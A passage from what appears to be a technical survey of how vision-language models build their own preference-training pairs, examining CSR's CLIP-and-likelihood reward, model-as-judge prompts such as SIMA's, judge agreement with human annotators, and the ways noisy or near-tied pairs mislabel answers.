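It is still unknown whether the training increased hallucination. On a test modelled on POPE, Janus-Pro answered "no" to almost every question both before and after training, so the test could not detect a change.

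Deducting points for objects missing from the references would create the opposite error. *SC-Captioner* (2025) points out that an existing caption metric can count a correct object as a hallucination because human captions leave out much of what an image shows. A candidate that mentioned a real handbag would then lose to one that omitted it. *SC-Captioner* addresses this with fuller lists from GPT-4o, but this means relying on a stronger model.

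Even a complete list of objects does not capture how they relate. *CapProbe* (2026) criticises metrics that match objects, attributes and relations in isolation, because they do not check which attribute belongs to which object. If the picture shows a red car and a blue bicycle, an answer with the colours swapped still contains all four matching words. The paper also notes that text-matching metrics cannot handle negation, so "there is no bench" may count as mentioning a bench.

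### How CSR combines likelihood and CLIP

*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* starts from the concern that a model judging its own answers may overlook the image, just as it does when writing them. CSR therefore adds the CLIP score to the likelihood. The score of a sentence is a weighted average, and the score of a whole answer $y$ is the sum over its sentences:

$$R(s) = \lambda\, R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)\, R_T(s), \qquad R(y) = \sum_{s \in y} R(s)$$

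The appendix sets $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the CLIP score has a weight of 0.9 and the likelihood 0.1. Under this formula, $\lambda = 1$ would leave out the likelihood, but one passage in the theory section describes it as leaving out the image score.

The score $R_T$ is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, while $R_I$ is often in the twenties. The table compares two invented captions of 15 tokens each. In the correct caption, every token has a probability of 0.8. The caption with the bench is more typical of the model, so each of its tokens has a probability of 0.9, but CLIP gives it a slightly lower score.

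| | Correct caption | Caption with the bench |
|---|---|---|
| $R_T$ | $0.8^{15} = 0.035$ | $0.9^{15} = 0.206$ |
| $R_I$ | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| $R$ according to the formula | 23.40 | 22.97 |
| $R$ without the factor of 100 in $R_I$ | 0.238 | 0.250 |

The model assigns the bench caption almost six times the probability of the correct one, but the correct caption ranks higher because its CLIP score is half a point higher. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the likelihood adds at most 0.1 to a sentence's score, so a CLIP difference of just over 0.11 outweighs it. If CLIP had instead given the bench caption 26.5, that caption would have ranked higher whatever the likelihoods.

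The ranking depends on the scale of the CLIP term. In the last row, that term is the plain cosine, without the factor of 100, so the likelihood matters more and the bench caption ranks first with the same weights.

CSR's reported results suggest that the actual scores use a different scale from the formula. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average reward in the first round was 0.489 for chosen answers and 0.455 for rejected ones, but the formula would give more than 20 for a single sentence. Dropping the factor of 100 would give about 0.23 per sentence, which fits the reported averages only if a typical answer had two sentences. Some other rescaling therefore seems likely, but the paper does not explain it, so readers cannot work out from the formula how much influence the likelihood had.

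Adding up sentence scores can also favour longer answers. $R_I$ is never negative and $R_T$ is always positive, so every additional sentence raises the total. Suppose an answer has two correct sentences that score 24 each, for a total of 48. Another answer contains the same two sentences and adds "A dog sits at her feet", which scores only 17 because there is no dog. Its total is 65, so it becomes the chosen answer. Dividing by the number of sentences would fix this example, since the first answer would average 24 and the second 21.7.

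The trained models' answers did not get consistently longer. Over three rounds, the 13B model's average caption length rose from 90 to 108, but the 7B model's fell from 89 to 83. This may be partly because the search compares candidates after every sentence, when they usually have the same number of sentences, so the bias mostly matters when answers end at different points.

Another weakness is that CSR uses a CLIP model with the same vision encoder as LLaVA. If the encoder does not capture a small object or the words on a sign, LLaVA may guess and CLIP may miss the mistake. Oh and Hwang's results suggest that the encoder's output often contains enough information to show that an object was invented, so not every CLIP error comes from details the encoder missed. A different encoder would still provide a more independent check.

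### What the CSR ablation measures

An ablation removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* compares CSR with versions that rank by likelihood alone or by CLIP alone. It averages 12 scores from ten benchmarks, after converting them so that higher is always better.

| Ranking score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 66.61 | 68.08 |
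| $R_T$ only | 68.46 | 68.12 |
| $R_I$ only | 67.49 | 69.23 |
| Both | 72.39 | 71.95 |

Either score alone added at most about two points, while the combination added 5.8 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger one. For the 7B model, more than half of that gain came from the two CHAIR measures, which count hallucinated objects. The model therefore learned something useful about the image from pairs ranked by the combined score.

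The comparison may slightly overstate the combination's advantage. For both model sizes, the table gives the combination's best average from five rounds of training, but it does not state how many rounds the other versions had. The main experiments use three rounds. Averages recalculated from the detailed results show that the 13B figure matches round three, but the 7B figure matches round five. The 7B model averages 72.39 after five rounds and 72.09 after three, and this 0.3-point difference cannot explain the main result.

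A separate experiment with different values of $\lambda$ is harder to reconcile with the formula. Averaged the same way, the results are 69.3 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 70.8 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 72.1 for $\lambda = 0.9$. Giving CLIP more weight appears to help, but the average falls to 67.5 when likelihood is removed entirely. If the scores were combined on the formula's scale, a weight of 0.9 would select nearly the same pairs as CLIP alone, and the two models should perform about equally well. Rescaling the scores first could explain the drop, perhaps because even a small weight on likelihood would then filter out awkward sentences that CLIP scores highly. Chance could also contribute, since the paper reports only one result for each setting.

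None of these experiments measures how often the labels are correct. Benchmark scores measure the model's performance after training, and they can rise whether 65% or 95% of the labels are right. They also depend on the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers and on any style the chosen answers share. Measuring label accuracy would require showing people a sample of the pairs and counting how often they prefer the chosen answer.

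The paper's theoretical argument doesn't settle this question either, because it assumes an idealized CLIP, while the real one makes the mistakes described above. The argument shows that adding an image score helps when a model relies too much on text, but only for a simplified linear model in which CLIP has learned from unlimited data and recovers the information that images and texts share.

### Using likelihood to pick the rejected answer

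CSR treats a high likelihood as a point in an answer's favour. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *M3PO*, use it to find mistakes that the model makes with confidence. The model writes 32 candidates, and a separate system gives each one an alignment score, $\text{MAS}$, for its relevance to the image, its accuracy and how well it follows the instruction. The candidate with the highest score becomes the chosen answer, $R_w$. The rejected answer is the remaining candidate $R_j$ with the highest value of

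$$S(R_j) = \text{MAS}(R_w) - \text{MAS}(R_j) - \alpha \max\bigl(0,\; \log P(R_w) - \log P(R_j) - \delta\bigr)$$

The first part gives a higher score to a candidate that is much worse than the chosen answer. The second part subtracts a penalty if the candidate is also much less probable. The settings are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

Suppose the chosen answer has an alignment score of 0.9 and a log-probability of −20. One candidate has an alignment score of 0.3 and a log-probability of −40, so its score is $0.6 - 0.5 \times 19.9 = -9.35$. Another has an alignment score of 0.7 and a log-probability of −19, so it avoids the penalty and scores 0.2. The first candidate is much worse, but the method rejects the second because the model is more likely to produce it in normal use.

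This makes the pair more relevant to the model's usual errors, but also more likely to be mislabeled. An error of just over 0.2 in an alignment score could reverse the order of 0.9 and 0.7, whereas reversing 0.9 and 0.3 would take an error three times as large. The numbers are invented, but log-probabilities of long answers can easily differ by tens of units, so if alignment scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalty will often determine the choice.

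Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it and choosing the rejected answer by alignment score alone. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on POPE fell from 87.35% to 87.00%, and the score on their instruction-following test fell from 71.8 to 71.2. Differences this small could be due to chance. The paper's "human preference" scores come from a simulation with GPT-4V. Gao and colleagues also get POPE's full name wrong, which is another reason to treat their results cautiously.

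M3PO's pairs are only partly self-curated. The model generates the answers and supplies the log-probabilities, but the alignment score that determines the chosen answer comes from CLIP or a similar model combined with GPT-4V.

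## Ranking answers by asking the model, and how often it agrees with people

Computed scores such as CLIP's often miss a single wrong detail. A developer can instead show both answers to a model, called a judge, and ask which is better. With self-curated pairs, the judge also wrote the answers and may repeat its own misreading of the image, so most methods give it extra help.

### The judging prompt in SIMA

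SIMA is the method that pairs one greedy answer with one sampled answer. To choose between them, Wang and colleagues show the model the image again, along with a long text prompt made up of these parts:

1. **The task.** The model has to compare two answers with a "ground truth", which is the reference answer from LLaVA's training data.
2. **Three criteria.** The better answer describes the objects in the reference accurately and adds few others. It also gets the relationships between objects right, and their attributes, such as colour.
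3. **The output format.** The model compares answer 1 with the reference, then answer 2, and only then gives the number of the better one. It has to pick one of them, so it cannot declare a tie.
4. **Two worked examples.** Each has a question, a reference answer, two candidates, a written comparison and a verdict.
5. **The new case.** This is the question, its reference answer and the two candidates.

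One worked example uses a picture of a horse in a field, and the reference mentions one potted plant. Answer 1 mentions two potted plants and a book on the ground, while answer 2 mentions neither plants nor a book. Answer 2 wins because it avoids those mistakes, and it is not penalized for leaving out the real plant. Answer 2 also describes a bridle on the horse, but the written comparison includes no check of that detail. In the other example, the question is why a rider has a number one on his chest, and the losing answer speculates that he may be the top-ranked participant. Both examples therefore teach the model to prefer the answer that adds less to the reference.

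All three criteria also refer to the reference, so a judge could follow the whole prompt by comparing texts, without looking at the image. SIMA therefore does not show that a model can judge its answers from the image alone. Wang and colleagues did not test the judge without the reference or without the image.

The SIMA paper argues that using the reference answers is reasonable because the model has already trained on them. That is true, and it means SIMA needs no new data. But a text-only GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, so the labels still depend on a stronger model's work. The prompt also can't be used on images that have no reference answer. As with reference captions, the model may penalize a correct detail that the reference leaves out.

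*Critique Before Thinking* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) later applied a similar self-judging step to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to InternVL2-2B, a newer small model. It instructs the judge to check objects, attributes and relationships, then the reasoning. If an answer has several steps, the judge must verify each one, because a wrong step can still lead to a correct final result. This matters for questions about charts or geometry, where SIMA's criteria offer little guidance on what makes an answer good.

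Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write an explanation for each question, based on the image and the reference answer. The model being trained was given these explanations when it wrote its candidate answers. A stronger model had therefore shaped the answers, although the paper presents the judging step as free of outside models.

### Checking one claim at a time

RLAIF-V, which samples all candidates with the same settings, simplifies the judge's task by splitting each answer into separate claims. It turns each claim into a yes-or-no question about the image, then combines the results into a score for the whole answer. "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" would become three questions: whether there is a woman, whether she is talking on a cell phone, and whether she is sitting on a bench. The judge doesn't need a reference answer for this.

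A simple calculation shows why smaller questions might help. Suppose two captions describe a woman on the phone, but one correctly says she is standing and the other says she is sitting on a bench. Each caption's score is the number of its claims that the judge accepts minus the number it rejects. Suppose also that the judge is right about each claim 90% of the time and that its mistakes are independent.

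Both captions make the same claims about the woman and the phone. If the judge gives the same verdict on those claims each time, they cancel out, and only the claims about standing and sitting affect the ranking.

| Claim about standing (true) | Claim about the bench (false) | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | Correct label | 81% |
| Accepted | Accepted | Tie | 9% |
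| Rejected | Rejected | Tie | 9% |
| Rejected | Accepted | Flipped label | 1% |

If a developer discards the ties, very few of the remaining labels are flipped, meaning that they mark the worse answer as chosen. A judge that compared the two captions directly and was right 90% of the time would flip 10% of the labels.

In practice, the model's mistakes on separate claims are unlikely to be independent. In the earlier plate example, the model predicts a fork and misses the knife. It may well accept the claim about the fork and reject the one about the knife, which would flip the label. Splitting the answer into claims does not correct a misreading that affects both.

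Claim-by-claim scoring can also favour answers that make few claims. If the score counts only rejected claims, an answer with one safe claim ranks above an answer with nine correct claims and one wrong one. Counting accepted claims as well, as in the calculation above, can instead favour answers with many claims, because extra true details offset a hallucination.

Amirloo and colleagues suggest that dividing the task this way could let weaker models give strong supervision, but they did not test the idea.

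### Judging video answers with a description

A video model can judge its own answers without any reference. In every round of the method by Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ISR-DPO*, a 7B model samples two answers to a question about a video at a temperature of 0.7. It also writes a detailed description of the video, and then uses that description to help it choose the better answer:

$$c_t \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(V, c_{t-1}), \qquad (y_w, y_l) \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(V, x, c_t, y_1, y_2)$$

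Here $V$ is the video, $x$ is the question, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers. In round $t$, the model $\pi_{\theta_t}$ writes a description $c_t$ from the video and its description from the previous round, $c_{t-1}$. DPO then trains the model on the pair, and the trained model starts the next round with the same 17,000 videos and questions.

A judge model may rely too much on what sounds plausible, and giving it a written description of the video is meant to make it rely more on what the video shows. To test this, Ahn and colleagues compared the judge's choices with those of human annotators. The judge agreed with the annotators 75.0% of the time with the description and 59.0% without it.

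Random guessing would match the human choice on about half of the pairs, so 59.0% is not much better than chance. With the description, the judge agreed with people considerably more often, but about one label in four still went against the human choice. The model also began with a round of DPO on another group's preference data, so it had not learned to judge entirely by itself.

A description can also introduce mistakes. If the model writes that a man in the video is holding a knife when he is holding a pen, the judge may prefer the answer that repeats the error. Because each description builds on the previous one, the mistake could carry over into later rounds.

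### SIMA's agreement test

Wang and colleagues tested their judge on 500 randomly chosen pairs. They picked the better answer in each pair themselves, then compared their choices with those of LLaVA and GPT-4V. GPT-4V received the same prompt as LLaVA, including the reference answer and the three criteria. They also tested LLaVA with a prompt without the criteria.

Raw agreement can be misleading because two judges sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

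$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two judges chose independently but each still picked each option as often as before. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

For LLaVA with the criteria, the authors chose answer 1 in 36.6% of pairs and answer 2 in 63.4%. The model chose answer 1 in 43.0% and answer 2 in 57.0%. The expected agreement is therefore $0.366 \times 0.430 + 0.634 \times 0.570 = 0.519$, and kappa is $(0.898 - 0.519)/(1 - 0.519) = 0.79$. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation on the published totals.

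| Judge | Chose answer 1 | Chose answer 2 | Agreement with the authors | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors | 183 | 317 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4V with criteria | 198 | 302 | 95.6% | 52.8% | 0.91 |
| LLaVA with criteria | 215 | 285 | 89.8% | 51.9% | 0.79 |
| LLaVA without criteria | 246 | 254 | 78.2% | 50.2% | 0.56 |

The kappas are approximate because the published figures contain small errors, though these don't change the overall result. GPT-4V's agreement rate implies 22 disagreements, so the two totals for answer 1 must differ by an even number, but they differ by 15. The row for LLaVA with criteria has a similar problem. The paper's text gives the gain from the criteria as 11.2 percentage points, but the table gives 11.6.

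The criteria clearly helped, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 11 points with samples of this size. Adding them changed the model's choice in about 20% of candidate pairs, including the market scene described earlier. If the authors' choices were correct and the sample was typical, about 1,700 of SIMA's 17,000 pairs have flipped labels, compared with about 3,700 without the criteria.

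The comparison with chance still makes the judge look somewhat better than it is. The authors preferred answer 2 in 63.4% of pairs, so a rule that always chose answer 2 would have matched them that often. LLaVA without the criteria beat this rule by only about 15 points.

The human judges were the authors, who had designed the criteria and presumably had them in mind when they chose. That would raise their agreement with any judge that used the same criteria. They do not report how often two of them agreed. Independent annotators who had not seen the prompt would give a more convincing test.

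### How often GPT-4V agrees with people

The VLFeedback study includes the missing comparison between people. Li and colleagues had volunteers compare pairs of answers under the same guidelines that GPT-4V used for its ratings. They used one sample from the general data and one from the red-teaming data, whose prompts are meant to provoke unsafe answers.

| Sample (200 pairs each) | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and GPT-4V |
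|---|---|---|
| General | 76% | 76% |
| Red-teaming | 69% | 71% |

*Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported 83.1% agreement between people and GPT-4V on 100 pairs. With samples this small, the difference from the later figure of 76% could easily be due to chance. The later figure is more useful because it comes from a larger sample and is reported with a human comparison.

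Agreement of 76% does not mean that GPT-4V was wrong in 24% of cases, because people make mistakes too. Suppose every pair has a correct order and each person finds it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.76$$

This gives $a \approx 0.86$. Even a perfect judge would agree with one of these people only 86% of the time, and GPT-4V's agreement rate would correspond to an accuracy of 86%, the same as a person's. The assumptions are too simple, since some pairs are much harder than others and people may value different things, but the calculation still shows that a judge's agreement rate means little unless we also know how often people agree with each other.

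Li and colleagues also show two cases in which every annotator disagreed with GPT-4V. In one, the question is whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. All the annotators said there is. For faithfulness to the image, GPT-4V scored the answer that denied this 5 out of 5 and the correct answer 1 out of 5. Averaged over the three aspects it rated, the wrong answer scored 5 and the correct one 3.7. DPO on this pair would therefore train the model to prefer the wrong answer.

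The other case concerns a picture of cattle in a barn. A long, rambling answer wrongly describes the picture as black and white and mentions ear tags that the annotators could not see. A short answer describes a cow and a calf. GPT-4V detected the color error but did not mark the ear tags as an error, and it gave the long answer an average score of 4. It gave the short answer 2.3 because it did not detect a calf. All the annotators preferred the short answer.

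GPT-4V also applied its scale inconsistently. It gave the supposedly false answer about the clock full marks for helpfulness, but cut the short answer about the cow to 1 because of a supposed error. Across the whole dataset, its ratings for helpfulness and faithfulness had very similar distributions. Li and colleagues think that its impression of how helpful an answer was probably influenced its judgement of how accurate it was, so the two ratings may not be independent even though they were requested separately.

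### Small and large judges on existing datasets

Amirloo and colleagues at Apple tested whether a larger model is a better judge. They measured how often each of two sizes of LLaVA-1.6 picked the answer that an existing dataset labels as chosen.

Their prompt, unlike SIMA's, contains no reference answer. They tell the model to choose the answer with less hallucination and more helpful information about the image, to favour concise answers to practical questions, and to avoid details not clearly visible. In one example, the question is how many people are in the pool. In one answer, a young man is surfing in the pool, and in the other, the water is the ocean. The 34B model chose the second answer, with the explanation that the picture shows no swimming pool.

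| Dataset | Where its labels come from | LLaVA-1.6-7B | LLaVA-1.6-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V's ratings | 79.1% | 90.9% |
| RLHF-V | Human corrections | 81.9% | 93.9% |
| POVID | Errors added by GPT-4V | 93.0% | 98.6% |

The larger model made less than half as many errors on every dataset, which is good evidence that a stronger judge helps, at least on pairs like these. For self-curated pairs, however, the column with the lower figures is the relevant one, because a 7B model has to judge its own answers.

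The labels are not always right. On VLFeedback, the test measures agreement with GPT-4V, whose choices matched people's only 76% of the time in the general sample. The 34B model might agree with GPT-4V so often partly because both favor some of the same qualities, such as detail.

POVID has a different weakness because LLaVA-1.6 was trained on its chosen answers. The model might recognise their wording without using the image, so the 93.0% figure could overstate how well the 7B model interprets images.

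In another experiment, Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models instead of prompting a model. One based on LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained on POVID ordered 99% of unseen POVID pairs correctly, but only 24% of RLHF-V pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another, trained on RLHF-V, ordered 86% of RLHF-V pairs correctly and 12% of POVID pairs.

Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to recognise which answer was the original. A model that learned from POVID to prefer the original would get most RLHF-V pairs wrong, because the original is the chosen answer in POVID but the rejected one in RLHF-V. The same reward models scored between 52% and 56% on VLFeedback, which uses unaltered answers. High accuracy on constructed pairs is therefore weak evidence that a judge can rank two ordinary samples.

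### Why the figures differ so much

The table puts the results side by side. The judges had different tasks, so a higher number does not always indicate a better judge.

| Judge | Extra information about the image | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V in SIMA's test | Reference answer | The paper's authors | 95.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 in SIMA's test, with criteria | Reference answer | The paper's authors | 89.8% |
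| LLaVA-1.5 in SIMA's test, without criteria | Reference answer | The paper's authors | 78.2% |
| GPT-4V in VLFeedback | None | Volunteers | 71% and 76% |
| Video model in ISR-DPO | Its own description | Human annotators | 75.0% |
| Video model without ISR-DPO's description | None | Human annotators | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B in Apple's test | None | Existing labels | 79.1% to 93.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B in Apple's test | None | Existing labels | 90.9% to 98.6% |

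GPT-4V's agreement with people was about 20 points higher in SIMA's test than in VLFeedback's. This is probably partly because SIMA provides a reference answer, which turns a question about an image into a comparison of texts. SIMA's judge also considers only accuracy, whereas VLFeedback's annotators had to weigh accuracy against helpfulness and ethical problems, and reasonable people can weigh these differently.

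The evidence on reference answers is mixed, though. Amirloo and colleagues added one to their prompt and saw no significant change in their evaluation or in the trained model. They suggest the open models they used could not follow multi-part instructions well enough to benefit. SIMA's worked examples may have helped LLaVA use the reference, but no experiment separates the effect of the examples from that of the reference.

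When a test forces a choice on every pair, agreement also depends on how many pairs are near-ties, with answers too close in quality for a careful person to order reliably. Suppose a judge and a person always agree on clear pairs and guess independently on near-ties. They agree 90% of the time if 20% of the pairs are near-ties, but only 75% of the time if half are, although neither judges any worse. If the test excluded near-ties, they would agree 100% of the time.

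The number of near-ties depends on where the answers come from. VLFeedback uses answers from twelve models, whose average ratings from GPT-4V ranged from 2.35 to 4.70 out of 5. A judge can often rank an answer from the best model against one from the worst without noticing any particular detail, but it usually can't do this with two samples from the same model. Apple's 79.1% for the 7B judge may therefore be too high for self-curated pairs, even if GPT-4V's labels were all correct.

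The 59.0% from Ahn and colleagues comes from the closest test of a model judging its own answers without outside help. That test used video, which is harder to follow than a single image, so a model might do better on photographs. SIMA's 89.8% is the best figure for a small model judging its own answers about images, but it applies only when the judge has a reference answer.

All of these judges are models from 2023 and 2024. Apple's comparison suggests that today's stronger models would make fewer mistakes on the same pairs. But a stronger model also writes better answers, and the errors left in them may be harder to spot, so its accuracy in judging its own answers may not rise as much.

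### Order, length and a preference for familiar answers

A judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Amirloo and colleagues checked their own judge and found no noticeable preference for the first or second answer. SIMA's totals, however, suggest a preference for answer 1. Without the criteria, LLaVA disagreed with the authors on 109 pairs, and the totals imply that it had chosen answer 1 in 86 of them. With the criteria, it had chosen answer 1 in about 41 of the 51 disagreements. GPT-4V also chose answer 1 more often when it was wrong.

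This pattern could reflect a preference for whichever answer comes first. But in the example that Wang and colleagues print, answer 1 is the sampled answer and answer 2 is the greedy one. If they always used this order, the judges may instead have liked something about sampled answers, such as extra detail. We cannot tell from the totals which explanation is right.

A developer can check for order bias by running the judge twice with the answers swapped. If it picks the first answer shown both times, its choice depended on position, and the developer can discard the pair. This doubles the number of judge runs. Randomising the order requires only one run per pair and prevents position bias from consistently favouring one decoding rule, but it leaves the individual errors in the data.

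Judges may also rate their own answers too highly. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged answers from twelve models, including itself, and gave its own answers the highest average rating, 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the next best model. GPT-4V probably was the best of the twelve, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been biased towards its own characteristics and detailed style. This bias should matter less when one model writes both answers, because both have its style, but the model can still prefer a hallucination that fits its language habits.

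Length bias has a stronger effect when training runs for several rounds. If the judge prefers longer answers, DPO makes the model write longer ones, and the next round starts from those. Ahn and colleagues tracked this effect over nine rounds. Without the video description, the chosen answers grew longer than with it, and the ratio of chosen to rejected length was also higher. In one example, the first-round answer was short and accurate, while the ninth-round answer described text shown in the video but also added irrelevant details and assumptions.

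The description reduced this bias, probably because the judge relied less on length once it had more information about the video. The resulting model also gave shorter answers on the test questions. In a direct comparison after nine rounds, GPT-4 judged this model's answers to be closer to the correct ones more often than those of the model trained without descriptions.

The VLFeedback team also warns that GPT-4V may favour long but inaccurate answers, as it did with the cattle. But length does not explain all of its choices. When Li and colleagues always marked the longest answer as chosen, the trained model did worse overall than the original model. Training on GPT-4V's ratings instead improved the original model on every benchmark they used.

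A prompt can also bias the judge toward answers that say too little. SIMA's instruction to avoid objects missing from the reference favours answers that mention fewer things, as does a score that counts only rejected claims. Either can reduce hallucination while making answers less informative. A quick comparison of the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers before training would reveal a strong bias toward longer or shorter answers.

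## Why the chosen and the rejected answer can look equally good

A judge that agrees with people on nine pairs out of ten may do much worse on another set of pairs, because some pairs are harder to order than others. Pairs from a single model tend to be hard to order. The two answers may be about equally good, or each may be better in a different way, and sometimes no label would help training much.

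### Five kinds of noisy pair

Suppose the model has to describe a picture of four planes over a beach. The table gives an invented pair of answers for each of five problems.

| Problem | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | "There are four planes in the sky." | "Four planes are flying." |
| Flipped label | "There are six planes." | "There are four planes." |
| Both wrong in different places | "Four planes fly over a forest." | "Six planes fly over a beach." |
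| Detail against accuracy | "There are planes in the sky." | "Four planes fly over a beach with a pier." |
| Style or length | "There are four planes." | "High up in the clear sky, one can admire six planes gliding gracefully along." |

Among noisy pairs, only those with flipped labels, where the worse answer is marked as chosen, are plainly incorrect. The others can agree with human choices, yet the model may still learn little from them or learn something unintended.

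When two answers are nearly tied in quality, the label is close to random. When both are wrong, even a sensible label favours an answer that contains an error. Yu and colleagues, the RLHF-V group, give the example of a clock, where ranking two flawed answers does not show what the exact time is.

The pair with the pier has no correct order until the developer decides how much to value detail. Sun and colleagues had their crowdworkers put accuracy first, but then trained a single reward model to cover both accuracy and helpfulness, so its score still combined the two.

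Benchmark results show the same trade-off. *Beyond Human Data* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, AAAI 2025) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with six versions of it trained on largely self-generated data, including the paper's own. On the AMBER benchmark, the four versions that hallucinated in fewer answers than the original also mentioned fewer of the labelled objects, and the two that mentioned more objects hallucinated in slightly more answers. The size of the drop in objects mentioned varied. RLAIF-V cut the share of answers with a hallucination from 35.1% to 16.0%, while the share of objects mentioned fell only from 51.8% to 50.2%. CSR cut hallucinations to a similar 16.9%, but mentioned only 45.0% of the objects.

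In the last row of the table, the label is right, but the answers differ in much more than the number of planes. *VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada et al., 2025) gives a similar example. The correct answer gives the number of planes in eight words, while a rejected answer with length bias gives a wrong number in 18 words and also mentions the planes' trails. A model could learn from such a pair to write shorter answers without learning to count.

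### The argument against self-made labels

The case against letting a model label its own answers rests on three premises:

1. Two samples from one model are usually close in quality.
2. The ranker's errors are not small compared with that gap.
3. The ranker shares the mistakes of the model that wrote the answers.

If the answers are close in quality, a noisy ranker will flip many labels. If the ranker also misreads the image in the same way as the model that wrote the answers, running it again will not fix those labels.

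### How close two samples are

Tan and colleagues report that randomly generated answers often have similar quality, which makes them unsuitable for preference training. They refer to a supplement for evidence, and the paper itself gives no figure for the quality gap. *LeanPO* (2025) similarly argues that it is hard to get genuinely different answers from video models through random sampling alone. Both papers use this claim to motivate methods that do not rely on ranking random samples, so independent measurements are important.

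In the on-policy experiment by Yu, Xu and colleagues, described earlier, all five sampled answers contained a hallucination or none did for close to half of the questions. For each remaining question, at most six of the ten possible pairs combine a clean answer with a flawed one, which happens when the answers split two against three. So at most about 30% of random pairs (60% of half the questions) could combine a clean answer with a flawed one. Not all the other pairs were near-ties, because two flawed answers may still differ in how many errors they contain.

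A better model may produce fewer useful pairs. If half of a model's answers contain an error, independently of one another, 50% of pairs have exactly one flawed answer. If a tenth do, the share falls to 18%, and in nearly all the other pairs neither answer contains an error.

A study of text-only models allows a rough comparison between answer pairs from one model and pairs from two. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) used a reward model to score answers from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The average reward gap between the best and worst of five answers to the same prompt was 0.017 for Gemma and 0.021 for Mistral. The average gap between one answer from each model was 0.020.

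Those gaps are similar because one of them is between the best and worst of five answers, which is about twice as wide as the gap between two random answers if rewards are roughly normally distributed. Two random answers from the same model would then be only about 0.009 apart, less than half the gap between answers from the two models. This supports the premise for random pairs, but a developer can offset much of the closeness by sampling more candidates and pairing the best with the worst.

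Some developers remove the pairs whose scores are closest. Rao and Rachuri set the cut-off at a difference of 0.5, about a fifth of their base model's average score. Such a filter is only as reliable as the score it uses.

### When a small gap is useful

Two nearly identical answers can still make a useful pair. If they differ only in that one has "four planes" and the other "six planes", the quality gap may be small, but the pair isolates the error that the model should unlearn. RLHF-V builds pairs of this kind from human corrections.

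Huang and Goyal turn the idea into a measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The measure is high when the answers differ clearly in reward but little in tokens and log-probability. With the same reward gap, a pair with $e_\Delta + p_\Delta = 59$ scores nearly eight times as high as one with $e_\Delta + p_\Delta = 459$.

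In Huang and Goyal's experiments, pairs from a single model had a higher DCRM than pairs from two models and generally produced better results. They then chose new pairs from the same sampled answers, using DCRM instead of the largest reward gap. For pairs that Llama 2 had sampled itself, this reduced the average reward gap from 0.028 to 0.025 and the edit distance from 427 to 370 tokens. They report that selecting by DCRM improved performance in every setting they tried.

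This is good evidence that a slightly smaller gap can be worth accepting if the answers are also more alike. But a separate reward model labeled the pairs, so the experiments do not show that a model can label such close pairs itself.

The two answers in a self-curated pair about an image are often similar in quality but worded differently. Wadhawan and colleagues measured the word-level edit distance and length difference between paired answers in several datasets. Their own pairs come from GPT-4o, which changes only the words that matter for the question.

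| Dataset | Source of the difference | Average word edits | Average length difference, in tokens | Pairs with a longer rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | Targeted edits by GPT-4o | 6 | 3 | 79% |
| POVID | Errors added by GPT-4V | 30 | 16 | 76% |
| RLAIF-V | Samples from one model | 62 | 15 | 55% |
| CSR | Sentence search within one model | 97 | 27 | 62% |

The chosen and rejected answers differ by about ten times as many words in RLAIF-V's pairs as in VaPR's, and by about sixteen times as many in CSR's. Longer answers may explain part of this, since they leave more room for edits. Still, if only one of 62 differing words concerns a hallucination, the pair does little to isolate it.

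In RLAIF-V, the length differences between chosen and rejected answers are random and almost cancel out. CSR has a consistent bias toward shorter chosen answers, by about 9 tokens on average, so training could reward brevity. One might expect the opposite bias from CSR's scoring formula.

### How many labels a noisy ranker flips

Even a pair whose answers differ by only one mistake is harmful if the worse answer is labeled as chosen. To estimate how often this happens, suppose the true quality of the multimodal model's answers to a question is normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$. The ranker's score for each answer is its true quality plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The errors are independent of quality and of each other.

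The true gap between two random answers, $G$, then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$, and the difference between the ranker's two errors, $E$, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The ranker orders the answers by the sign of $G + E$, so it flips the label when $E$ has the opposite sign from $G$ and a larger magnitude.

To find the probability, divide $G$ and $E$ by their standard deviations and plot the result as a point on a plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. The flipped labels fall into two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(\sigma/\tau)$, out of a full circle of $2\pi$:

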